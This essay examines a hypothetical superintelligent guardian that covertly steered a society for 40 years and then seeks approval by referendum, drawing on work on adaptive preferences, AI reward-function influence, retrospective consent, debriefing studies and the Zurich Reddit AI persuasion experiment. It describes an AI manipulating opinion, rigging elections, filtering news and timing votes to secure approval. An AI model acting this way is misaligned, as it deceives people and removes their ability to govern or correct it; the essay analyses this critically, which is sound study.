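Another proposal concerns people who adjust their own preferences to fit what they can get. The best-known example is the fable that the political theorist Jon Elster used in *Sour Grapes* (1983), in which a fox can't reach some grapes and so decides that he doesn't want them. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*, and many suspect that oppressed people's contentment is often adaptive.

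In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) discusses adaptive preferences from a broadly liberal standpoint, which takes consent very seriously but admits that it is often suspect. A preference is adaptive if it changes because an option is out of reach, without the person learning anything new about how good the option is. Enoch's example is a music lover who realises that she can't become a great composer and comes to prefer philosophy, and would still prefer it if a musical career miraculously became possible. Enoch separates such preferences from sensible choices among bad options. A fox who still wants the grapes but decides that they aren't worth the climb has not adapted, and neither has a woman who enters a polygamous marriage because the only alternative in her community is to stay single.

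The fable of the fox and the grapes does not describe the guardian's subjects very well before year 40. The fox gives up on the grapes because he knows he can't have them, but people under covert rule thought they governed themselves. The closest cases are probably campaigners who gradually stopped caring about politics after the guardian repeatedly made their candidates lose.

The danger that the ruler's power will shape people's approval grows after the disclosure, when they learn that a superintelligence has ruled them for 40 years and that they may be unable to remove it. Wanting to govern themselves would then be painful, and they would feel better if they decided that self-government was overrated. They would have time to talk themselves into this during the several years they need to read the records. A guardian that wanted an honest vote would first have to show convincingly that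 a no vote would end its rule.

Enoch thinks there is something irrational about adaptive preferences, because they respond to the wrong kind of reason. If somebody offers a man a large sum to believe that the number of stars is even, the money gives him a reason to have the belief but isn't evidence that it's true. Similarly, the misery of wanting something unattainable is a reason to stop wanting it, but isn't evidence that it's worthless. But Enoch denies that this irrationality makes the preferences any less a person's own. Adapting can also be wise, since it may be how someone who can't escape oppression survives.

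If Enoch is right, the critics need to show more than that many voters had adapted to being ruled, because those voters' approval might still be their own.

### Preferences with an unjust history

Enoch distinguishes two sorts of autonomy: sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say over one's own life, and nonalienation, which is roughly living by values that are really one's own. A voter who fills in her ballot without threats has sovereignty, but she may lack nonalienation. Enoch describes a woman who sincerely prefers that the men in her family eat well while she goes hungry, though a patriarchal society seems to have instilled this preference in her. He judges such a preference by whether injustice helped produce it. The hungry woman was wronged by other people, while the music lover only came up against the limits of her talent.

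To apply this to the referendum, people first have to decide whether the guardian's influence was unjust, which is a large part of what they hoped to learn from the referendum. They can discount the votes on this ground only if they already know that secretly steering a society is unjust, and in that case they don't need to discount the votes to reach that conclusion.

Some acts avoid this circularity because they are wrong whether or not covert rule is. Stealing a candidate's letters is one example, so any contempt for the candidate's party that the theft causes among voters has an unjust origin. The case is harder when a guardian steals nothing and only selects which truths people hear. Its critics would have to argue that people are entitled to news that no hidden ruler has filtered, which is plausible but close to assuming that covert rule is wrong.

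Pettigrew argues in the Blog of the APA that injustice alone is too blunt a test, because unjust pressure undermines consent only when it works in certain ways. A woman whose family punished her for wanting things may come to give everything away, because sincerely wanting nothing is the safest way to avoid punishment. If she then offers a guest an ornament from her shelf, it seems wrong for him to take it. Another woman may live in a society whose films, schools and politicians all teach that only productive lives have value. If she agrees to a dangerous operation so that she can keep working, her consent also seems less than fully effective, because she was free to think for herself but had no access to other ways of thinking.

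Pettigrew's contrasting case is Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of unjust pressure from a partner and from society. Years of looking after the child change how Holt sees parenthood. Holt once found the child's games dull and repetitive, but now sees them as how the two of them became close. Pettigrew holds that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from paying attention to parenthood itself.

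The guardian that selects true information looks like the society with the one-sided films, because it left people able to think but withheld some of the information they needed. Holt's case helps the guardian less than it might seem to. Its subjects had lived under its rule for decades, but they didn't know they were ruled, so their attention went to their work, their families and the peace. Their liking for peace could rest on the sort of attention Pettigrew describes, but their liking for a hidden ruler could not, at least until they had lived for some time with a ruler they knew about.

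Discounting people's preferences also carries a risk. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) explains that Enoch thinks nonautonomous choices lack the usual protection against interference by others. Critics who say that the yes voters aren't speaking for themselves may therefore give somebody an excuse to overrule 80% of the public for its own good, which is an argument the guardian could also use to defend its rule.

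### Would people disown the view if they knew?

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that leaves more to the people concerned. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she would not disown it on learning how she came by it. Williams similarly asked whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. The daughter who hears that her mother taught her to like vegetables probably won't disown the taste, but a man who learns that a drinks company paid his friends to praise its beer may stop liking it.

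This test suits the guardian's case better than the others do, and it gives disclosure a new use. Until the rule is disclosed in year 40, nobody can say what people would think if they knew about it. Afterwards, the voter who heard 30 favourable facts and five unfavourable ones can look up the other 65 and either keep her opinion or drop it. If she keeps it, her approval seems much more her own than before, even though the guardian's selection of facts first led her to it.

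The weakness of this test is that the guardian may also have influenced how a person reacts to the news. Suppose a voter reads in the records that the guardian cultivated his fondness for it over 20 years, and he says he is very glad it did. He passes the test because he disowns nothing, but a thorough manipulator would produce the same reply. Christman therefore requires the reflection itself to be free of distorting influences. This is sensible, but it brings back the original problem, because people now have to decide whether 40 years of selected news distorted the voter's reflection.

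Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, describes a deep division among philosophers about what autonomy requires. Formal accounts, such as Christman's test, define it by the structure of a person's attitudes or the procedure that led to them, and allow those attitudes to have any content. Other accounts also require the ability to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices. A defender of the second kind of account could ask whether the fond voter can still see any reason for people to govern themselves. If he can, but thinks the peace outweighs it, he is disagreeing with the critics. But if he can no longer see why anyone would care about self-government, he has lost an ability that autonomy requires on this account, and learning the history won't restore it.

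The test also has no single result for the 80% who voted yes, because some of them would stand by their approval and others would be horrified. Experiments can partly show how people respond when they find out that somebody has secretly influenced them.

### Whose values should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. Researchers usually train an AI to score as high as it can on a *reward function*, a rule that gives each result a number according to how much people want it, and they normally treat that rule as fixed. In this model, the person has a changing "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another.

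Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would want to see them always, even if he later stopped believing. The AI can fully satisfy either preference, but not both.

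The guardian's case has the same form. Suppose that before any influence people value a decade of self-rule at 10 and a decade of guidance at 4, and that after ten years of guidance they value self-rule at 3 and guidance at 9. Leaving the war aside for now, four decades of self-rule would be worth 40 and four decades of guidance 16 by the original values, but 12 and 36 by the later ones. People are sure of their answer under either set of values, but they vote in the referendum only after their values have changed.

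Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards an AI might follow in such a situation. The table applies them to a guardian that can either guide people for four decades or leave them alone. The last column covers a case where the guardian's influence is stronger, so people end up valuing guidance at 14 a decade.

| Standard | Whose values score each decade | If guidance ends up worth 9 | If guidance ends up worth 14 |
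|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those people hold at the time | Leave alone, 40 to 31 | Guide, 46 to 40 |
| Final | Those people hold at the end | Leave alone, 40 to 36 | Guide, 56 to 40 |
| Initial | Those people held at the start | Leave alone, 40 to 16 | Leave alone, 40 to 16 |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have held without the AI | Leave alone, 40 to 16 | Leave alone, 40 to 16 |
| Constrained real-time | Those people hold at the time, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave alone; guidance is forbidden | Leave alone; guidance is forbidden |
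| Myopic | Those people hold now, looking only one decade ahead | Leave alone, 10 to 4 | Leave alone, 10 to 4 |
| Privileged | One set that the designers pick as correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set people could come to hold; guidance must do at least as well as inaction on all of them | Leave alone; guidance fails on the original values | Leave alone; guidance fails on the original values |

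The final standard most resembles the guardian's referendum, because people judge the whole period by the values they hold at its end. It is attractive because people often get wiser. But Carroll and colleagues describe it as "carte blanche" for influence, because the AI ignores people's earlier views and can benefit by changing their later ones.

Even so, on the first set of numbers an AI that followed the final standard would leave people alone. When each future is scored by the people who would live in it, self-governing people are slightly more satisfied than guided people, at 10 a decade against 9. The voters in year 40 instead consider how they would like self-rule now, rate it 3, and vote for guidance. A large majority can therefore sincerely approve of a ruler that left people less satisfied than they would have been without it.

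When guidance ends up worth 14, the AI has a reason to reshape people. But it is hard to say what the 14 means, because the 10 comes from a different kind of person and nobody has ever been both kinds at the same time.

The real-time standard counts only how people feel as they go along, but it can still reward influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases, where the AI can change a person's values once and permanently. If the long-run average satisfaction after the change is higher than the best available without it, the standard favours the change whenever the AI plans far enough ahead. Suppose guidance scores 4 in the first decade and 11 in each later one, while leaving people alone scores 10 every decade. The totals are level at 70 after seven decades, and guidance is ahead by 81 to 80 after eight. A guardian would therefore choose guidance if it planned for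 80 years, but not if it planned for 40.

Carroll and colleagues think existing systems already come close to both standards. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time standard. Chatbots are commonly trained by having people compare answers after reading them, which resembles the final standard and may help explain why chatbots learn to flatter.

Sticking to people's original values seems safer and would have kept the guardian out, but it also prevents people from changing their minds for good reasons. If the public of year 0 had held some cruel prejudice, an AI following their original values would serve that prejudice for 40 years. Such an AI can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

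The natural shifts standard allows for changes in people's values by using the values they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. For the guardian's subjects, those are the values of a public that never existed. The standard also excludes values that people would reach only because an AI helped them think better, even though good teachers give the same kind of help.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, comes closest to requiring approval under every set of values people could come to hold. The AI may influence people only if the result is at least as good as inaction under each set, and it then looks for a course that no alternative beats under all of them. Guidance fails this test in the table, because people with the original values prefer to be left alone. The drawback is that the AI will often be unable to do anything.

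The result changes if the war would take 30 off the total on either set of values unless the guardian prevents it. Inaction is then worth 10 on the original values and −18 on the later ones. Four decades of guidance are worth 16 and 36, so guidance now passes. Stopping the war once and then leaving people to govern themselves is worth 40 and 12, which also passes, and neither course beats the other on both sets of values. If the war would take off only 20, inaction is worth 20 on the original values, and guidance fails again. A terrible enough war can therefore make 40 years of guidance acceptable under this standard, but not preferable to stopping the war and then leaving.

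Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either encourage influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. They also note that the same numbers can look sinister or benign depending on the story attached to them. If the AI is a therapist and Bob starts with an addict's reward function, changing him seems kind. The fall from 10 to 3 in people's rating of self-rule is just as ambiguous, because the scores would be the same whether people had learned something about self-government or the guardian had worn them down.

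## What studies show about judgment after covert influence is disclosed

Researchers have studied smaller versions of what would happen in year 40, since they can't put a whole population under a hidden ruler. Psychiatrists have asked patients what they think of compulsory treatment once they are home. Psychologists have planted false beliefs in volunteers, told them the truth, and measured how much of each belief remained. In April 2025 the members of an internet forum learned that AI accounts had been arguing with them for four months.

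### Patients whom doctors overruled

Doctors can keep some psychiatric patients in hospital against their will. A traditional defence of this is that the patients will be grateful later, which the psychiatrist Alan Stone called the "thank you" theory. Researchers can test the theory by interviewing the same patients twice.

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of their arrival at two American hospitals. They interviewed 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge, when nobody was legally compelling them to have treatment. Of 64 patients who had first said they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed it changed their minds.

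This result supports the theory less than it first seems to, because the patients' other answers hardly changed. They still thought their admission had been as coercive as they had said at the time, and they felt no better about it. Gardner and colleagues found little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even when they now accepted that they had needed treatment. Because these other answers stayed the same, it is also unlikely that the patients were just in a better mood at the second interview.

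Among patients who denied needing to be in hospital, 20 of the 45 who felt coerced later changed their minds (44%), compared with 13 of the 18 who did not feel coerced (72%). Many of the 64 had signed themselves in. Among those whom doctors had committed, only 39% changed their minds.

A yes vote in the guardian's referendum could hide the same division. A voter may accept that somebody had to prevent the war and still be just as offended that nobody asked her.

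Gardner and colleagues interpret their results using an argument from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. He thought that later approval by enough patients may show that doctors were right not to give the patients' earlier refusals too much weight, but that it doesn't cancel those refusals. This treats approval as evidence, not as authorisation. The guardian would find the argument harder to use, because its subjects never had a chance to refuse.

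Other follow-ups have produced very different figures. In England, researchers identified 1,570 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals, interviewed 778 of them in about the first week, and reached 396 a year later. Of those 396, 40% thought their admission had been justified. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, reports that 63% of patients approved of their admission after three months. In an Irish study, 60% did after a year.

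The highest figure comes from a London hospital where researchers also tested *capacity*, roughly the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular treatment decision. They found 115 new patients who lacked it and saw 94 of them again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of them said doctors had made the right decisions for them. Among the patients who still lacked capacity, 49 could answer the question and only 20 said yes.

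| Patients | When researchers asked again | Share they could not re-interview | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania and Virginia, those who first denied needing hospital | A few weeks after discharge | 38% of all patients first interviewed | 52% of 64 |
| Ten European countries | Three months | 33% | 63% of 1,353 |
| England | One year | 49% | 40% of 396 |
| Ireland | One year after discharge | 16% | 60% of 68 |
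| London, those who regained capacity | Discharge or one month | 18% of those who lacked capacity | 83% of 35 |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the questions differed. The Americans were asked whether they had needed hospital, the English whether their admission was justified, and the Londoners whether the decisions were right. Somebody could easily say yes to one and no to another.

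The London result is the most encouraging for the guardian, since it suggests that people whose judgment recovers mostly endorse what others decided for them. But 35 patients is a small number, and some were still in hospital and may have hoped that agreeing would get them home sooner. The capacity test also asks whether patients appreciate their illness and the point of treatment, so those who agree with their doctors are probably somewhat more likely to pass. Most importantly, the doctors had evidence that these patients couldn't make the decision at the time, whereas the guardian overruled millions of adults who could.

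Missing patients also make the approval rate uncertain. In England, about 158 of the 396 people whom researchers reached after a year approved. Another 382 had dropped out since the first interview, so the true share could be anywhere from 20%, if they all disapproved, to 69%, if they all approved. The researchers suspected that a full count would have lowered their figure. The guardian's referendum would likewise miss everyone who died before year 40.

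Approval also moved in different directions over time. In Ireland, the share of patients who said their admission was necessary fell from 72% near the start to 60% over the year. A third of the patients changed their minds, and most of them came to see the admission more negatively. This fits Tziporah Kasachkoff's objection that people who approve at one time may not approve later.

### Why some patients never come round

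Katsakou and colleagues asked former involuntary patients why they thought their admission was right or wrong. Those who still thought it was wrong tended to believe that less coercive help could have dealt with their problems, and they experienced the hospital as a lasting threat to their independence. Patients with mixed views agreed that the hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that a shorter voluntary stay or care at home might have done the same.

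The participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* were similarly divided. Over half had undergone compulsory treatment. Many later acknowledged that inpatient care had been necessary, especially to improve their nutrition, but their overall view of it remained negative. In the ten-country study, 58% of patients whom staff had forcibly medicated later approved of their admission, compared with 65% of the others.

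People living under the guardian could similarly complain that it should have offered to help openly in year 1. The patients' answers suggest that this complaint would remain even after a full and convincing account of the war, because it doesn't depend on denying the danger.

Later approval can also depend on how things turned out. In *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010) followed up 704 people treated in a German intensive care unit for brain and nerve disorders, sending questionnaires to them or their relatives a year later. Consent depended on how well the patient had recovered. Where the patient could live independently, 91% consented in retrospect. The doctors had made their decisions before anyone knew how well the patient would recover, so later consent partly reflects luck.

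Relatives don't always give the answer that patients would. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports on people who had surgery for bleeding in the brain. All 27 patients who could answer for themselves approved of the operation, but only 25 of the 31 people answering on a patient's behalf did. The patients who needed someone to answer for them were probably in worse condition, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the result is a reason for caution about letting a daughter vote on behalf of a father who died in year 20.

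### What is left after a debriefing

In a *debriefing*, a psychology experimenter tells participants what a study was really about and which of the things they heard were false. This resembles the disclosure in year 40 on a very small scale, and researchers can measure what people believe afterwards.

In the classic experiments, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates an unfamiliar task, which was to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They then told the students that they had done well or badly, whatever their actual answers. Afterwards the experimenters admitted that they had assigned the results at random. Even so, students who had received good results continued to rate their own ability more highly than students who had received bad ones. Observers who had watched both the false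 feedback and the debriefing also kept their first impressions. (Some students may reasonably have doubted the second story, having just learned that the first was a lie.)

Ross and colleagues found that a fuller debriefing worked much better. When the experimenters also explained how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, this generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves.

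Beliefs seem to persist partly because people explain them. A student who is told that she is good at spotting real suicide notes may recall that friends bring her their troubles, and she still has that reason to believe it after learning that her score was invented. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and asked some of them to write down why this might be so. They then revealed that the cases were fictitious. People still held their theories about firefighters, and the results suggested that their explanations had helped to sustain those theories.

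The scientist who lost her grant in year 8 has had 32 years to explain to herself why her idea was weak. She may have decided that she was careless with statistics or never had much imagination. When she reads that the guardian moved the money, she loses her original evidence for these beliefs but keeps the evidence she has collected since, so her opinion of herself could barely change even if the guardian told her the whole truth.

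### Political opinions that people never held

Explanations have a similar effect in politics. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people at a Swedish university to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policies, such as bringing schools back under national control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person, but the software had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out their answers, while the rest also gave reasons for them. Anyone who noticed a mistake could change it.

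The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232. In both, people corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the others as their own. The researchers then asked about the same policies again on paper, a few minutes later and a week later. When people in the first experiment had accepted an altered answer, their new answer was on the opposite side from their original view 73% of the time after a few minutes and 41% of the time after a week. In the second experiment, the figures were 67% and 47%. For unaltered answers, the share was between 11% and 17%. The shift was larger among people who had given reasons for the views they didn't hold.

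Strandberg and colleagues debriefed people only after the last survey, so these results show how long an influence lasts when nobody has disclosed it. The views of people who corrected their answers barely moved, which is the best clue about the effect of discovery. But these people were also more confident in their views to begin with, and might have been hard to shift anyway. People who were more involved in politics were no better at catching the changes to their answers, though people who scored well on a short test of analytical thinking were.

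The guardian's influence was less crude because it didn't need to tell people they held opinions they had never expressed. But a voter whose candidate lost after the guardian leaked his letters would spend the next few years explaining to friends why she had stopped supporting him. By year 40 those reasons would feel like her own, and in an ordinary sense they would be hers.

### AI writing assistants

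Experiments with AI writing tools come closer to the guardian's methods. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest arguments for one side. Its suggestions affected both the opinions in people's posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own answers to a survey afterwards.

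Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes moved towards the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

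Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they started writing and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift.

This result seems to conflict with the 1975 finding that a fuller debriefing usually works. One difference is that Ross and his colleagues explained to students how a false impression survives, whereas a short notice that an AI is biased leaves people to work out for themselves how the bias affected them. People who are sure it had no effect have no reason to change anything.

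The influence also differed in kind from a false score. Once the experimenter admits to inventing a score, a student who still believes it is making a mistake, but an argument against the death penalty may be good even if a biased program suggested it. A writer who keeps the opinion after the debriefing may have failed to correct for the bias, or she may have considered the argument and agreed with it. The survey can't distinguish between the two.

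A guardian that steers people with carefully chosen true stories works much more like the writing assistant. When it discloses that it selected the news, a voter can't just dismiss what she read, because all of it was accurate. She would have to look up what the guardian left out, and the experiments suggest that most people wouldn't think they needed to. This also makes Christman's test too easy to pass, since some people will disown nothing because they don't believe they were influenced.

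### How people judge whoever influenced them

People who keep an opinion may still resent whoever gave it to them. The evidence varies a lot with how the influence worked.

A *nudge* steers people's choices without removing any of the options. One common nudge is a default, such as a donation box that is already ticked on a form. In *Experiencing default nudges*, Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström (2024) ran three experiments with 2,083 people and found that more of them made the generous choice when it was the default. People given that default didn't report feeling less autonomous or less satisfied with their choice than people given other arrangements, even when the researchers disclosed the nudge. In his thesis, *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges*, Michaelsen adds that disclosure didn't make people less likely to go along with the nudge, and concludes that people generally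 see default nudges fairly positively.

The nudges in these experiments differ from the guardian's rule, even though the guardian would like to present its rule as a long series of them. People in the experiments could see the box and untick it, whereas a voter in year 8 had no way to opt out of the leaked letters. The experiments also had low stakes and an aim that most people share.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was much closer to covert rule. In the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a mark called a delta to anyone who succeeds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers ran AI accounts there without the knowledge of the users or moderators. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts claimed to be, among others, a sexual assault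 survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. According to *Zurich Uni’s secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors’ opinions*, the researchers used each person's earlier posts to try to tailor replies to their age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Their draft paper reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters. iAfrica reports that users never said they suspected AI had written the comments, and that the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

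The moderators heard about the experiment only after it was over, and they told the users in late April. The delay was a few weeks rather than 40 years, and the researchers had changed a few opinions but had not affected any elections. They said they had acted for the public good and, according to The Decoder, argued that the findings would help people understand and resist manipulation by AI. The reception was still hostile, and the moderators filed a complaint with the university and said that people do not come to the forum "to be experimented upon".

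Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also reports that the university's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study and gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers then decided not to publish their results.

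Outsiders also didn't consider good intentions and small risks a sufficient justification. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to inform them of the risks even when these are low. Her point applies to the guardian, whose subjects unknowingly provided the data it needed to steer them.

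The moderators feared that publication would encourage other people to run similar experiments. This is similar to Locke's fear that a good prince's reign sets a precedent for worse princes. A guardian that released detailed records of how it had managed a society for 40 years would be giving others something close to instructions for doing the same.

The contrast with the nudge experiments probably has several causes. The Reddit accounts used false identities, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI, to argue about subjects people cared about. The two sets of reactions also came from different groups. The nudge researchers asked everyone in their samples, while the loudest reactions to the Zurich experiment came from moderators, lawyers and ethicists. Many ordinary users may not have minded much. The deltas don't show whether they did, because users awarded them before they knew they had been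 arguing with a machine.

### Getting used to what is already in place

People may also warm to a policy just because it has taken effect, even when nobody steers them. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin reported three field studies that compared people's attitudes in the days just before and after a change everybody knew was coming. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new limits on where people could smoke in Ontario, and the inauguration of Donald Trump as president.

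In each case, people viewed the change more favorably once it had taken effect. Part of the Ontario evidence is that smokers whom Laurin surveyed just after the ban recalled having smoked less in the newly forbidden places than smokers had reported just before it, which made the ban seem less of a loss. A few days is too short a time to judge whether a ban works, so people probably had not simply discovered that the new policies worked.

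Like Elster's sour grapes, this effect would begin only after the guardian had announced itself and people knew they had to live under its rule.

Laurin's results are hard to reconcile with those of the psychiatric patients, who didn't come to feel better about having been coerced. One possible explanation is that the patients had gone home and no longer had to live under coercion, whereas San Franciscans still couldn't buy the bottles. Another is that people find it harder to forgive personal treatment than a general rule. If the first explanation is right, a guardian still in power when people vote will get a higher score than one that has already stepped down, even if both governed equally well.

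### From one week to 40 years

Most of the experiments on influence lasted less than an hour, and the longest follow-up came after a week. They are too short to show whether influence fades, which largely determines whether 40 years of steering would have a much larger effect.

If a month of steered news moves the average voter 4 points on a 100-point scale, and half of any shift disappears each month, the total shift levels off at 8 points (4 + 2 + 1 + …), however long the guardian rules. Three months after the guardian stops steering the news, 1 point is left. The partial fading in the Swedish experiments is compatible with this rate of decay, and on these figures a public that waited a year before voting would hardly be influenced.

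But each month might also leave a permanent shift of 0.02 points, because people act on their opinions. They join a party, change newspapers, marry someone who agrees with them and raise their children accordingly. Over 480 months, these shifts would add up to 9.6 points. Many of the estimates in the Swedish experiments had a margin of error of several points, so an experiment of that size could not have detected a shift of 0.02 points. The most important kind of influence for the referendum might therefore be too small to measure in any laboratory.

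Experimenters also have a basis for comparison that the guardian's public lacks. Strandberg and his colleagues could measure how far opinions had moved because they had everyone's original answers and could look at policies that the software had left alone. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues had a control group. In year 40, most voters have no adult opinions from before the guardian's rule, and there is no comparable population that reads the news without the guardian. Opinion polls from year 0 would help a little, but they came from a different generation, and opinions would have changed over 40 years anyway.

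The volunteers also knew they were in a study, even if they were wrong about its purpose, and they could go home when it ended. The psychiatric patients knew who had overruled them and roughly why. Only the Reddit users did not know they had been subjects until they learned what had been done to them. No one has studied this kind of disclosure in people who had lived with the influence since childhood.

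## Ways of seeking a judgment the guardian has not shaped

Approval is evidence that the guardian's rule was justified only if people would have been less likely to approve of an unjustified one. Suppose that before the referendum, a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule was justified. She gives the yes side an 80% chance of winning if the rule was justified and a 30% chance if it was not. Across 100 justified cases and 100 unjustified ones, she would expect the yes side to win 80 and 30, so 80 of its 110 wins would come from justified cases. A yes result should therefore raise her confidence to 73%, and a no result should lower it to 22%.

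Now suppose the guardian has shaped opinion so much that a yes result is 95% likely whether or not its rule was justified. The yes side then wins 95 justified cases and 95 unjustified ones, so the result leaves the historian at 50%. The voters may be sincere, and may even be right, but she has learned nothing from them. If the guardian's influence is weaker, so that a yes result is 95% likely when its rule was justified and 60% likely when it wasn't, a yes result still raises her confidence to 61%. Williams's critical theory principle rejects approval that the ruler's power produced, whereas this calculation only gives it less weight.

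### Choosing the moment

The guardian could get a similar result without changing anyone's mind. Public opinion moves with events, and a superintelligence can forecast how a vote would go. Suppose an unjustified guardian has a 30% chance of winning a vote in any given year, independently of other years. If it can wait up to ten years for a favourable forecast, its chance of finding one is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A justified guardian would almost certainly find one too, so a yes vote would raise the historian's confidence only to 51%. Real opinion changes more slowly, but the guardian can choose any time within 40 years.

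The guardian can also choose when to stop the debate. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) models a leader who controls how much information becomes public but can't falsify any of it. Suppose voters start out 50% sure that the rule was justified and will approve it once they are two-thirds sure. A guardian that wants outright approval releases its files one at a time and calls the vote as soon as confidence reaches two-thirds. If confidence never reaches that level, the guardian keeps releasing files until the truth is clear.

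A justified guardian always wins approval this way, and an unjustified one wins it half the time. If voters weigh the evidence correctly and are two-thirds sure when they approve, two out of three approvals must go to justified guardians. Among 100 guardians of each kind, all 100 justified ones win, so 50 unjustified ones must win too, though none of those 50 would have won if every file had been open.

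USC Today illustrates the idea with a drug company that must publish all its studies. If early trials find no short-term side effects, the company may not run any more. In the model, the leader knows no more than the voters, so voters can't infer anything from the leader's decision to stop. But the guardian has read its own files, so voters who see it close the archive early should assume the remaining files are as damaging as they could be.

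The time between the disclosure and the vote may also indicate whether the guardian is hiding something. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models people who have something to reveal before a deadline. Releasing it early looks more confident but gives the public longer to find faults, so those with something to hide tend to release later. The timing of scandals about American presidents seeking re-election fits this prediction. By this reasoning, a guardian that opened its records two weeks before the referendum would deserve suspicion. But *Not Only What but Also When* models firms that hold several pieces of information, and finds that the market interprets later disclosures more favourably. A guardian that knows how voters interpret a delay can also choose one that reassures them.

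### The Stockholm trial

Stockholm's congestion charge, a weekday fee for driving into or out of the inner city, shows how much the date of a vote can matter even when nobody hides anything. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys. Among people who had made up their minds, 43% supported the charge in 2004 and 34% in 2005, shortly before it began. Stockholm ran the charge as a trial from January 3 to July 31, 2006, and by April support had reached 53%. The referendum was on September 17, according to a summary of *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009). The yes side won by 53% to 47%, and the charge returned permanently in August 2007.

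Voters would probably have rejected Stockholm's congestion charge in 2005. A clear majority in Edinburgh voted against a charge before it was introduced, as Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* notes. In *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, Börjesson advises cities not to hold a referendum just before a charge starts, because support dips then. That advice is sensible for anyone who already knows the charge is a good idea, and the guardian would make the same argument against holding a vote before its own rule began.

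Like the guardian, the politicians who introduced the trial acted first and sought approval later. Stockholm's mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls, but her party then agreed to the trial in return for the Green party's support in national government. But drivers knew they were paying, and everybody knew that a vote was coming. Opponents had demanded the vote and had months to campaign. The parties promised to respect the result. Officials switched the charge off before the referendum, so a no vote would have kept it off.

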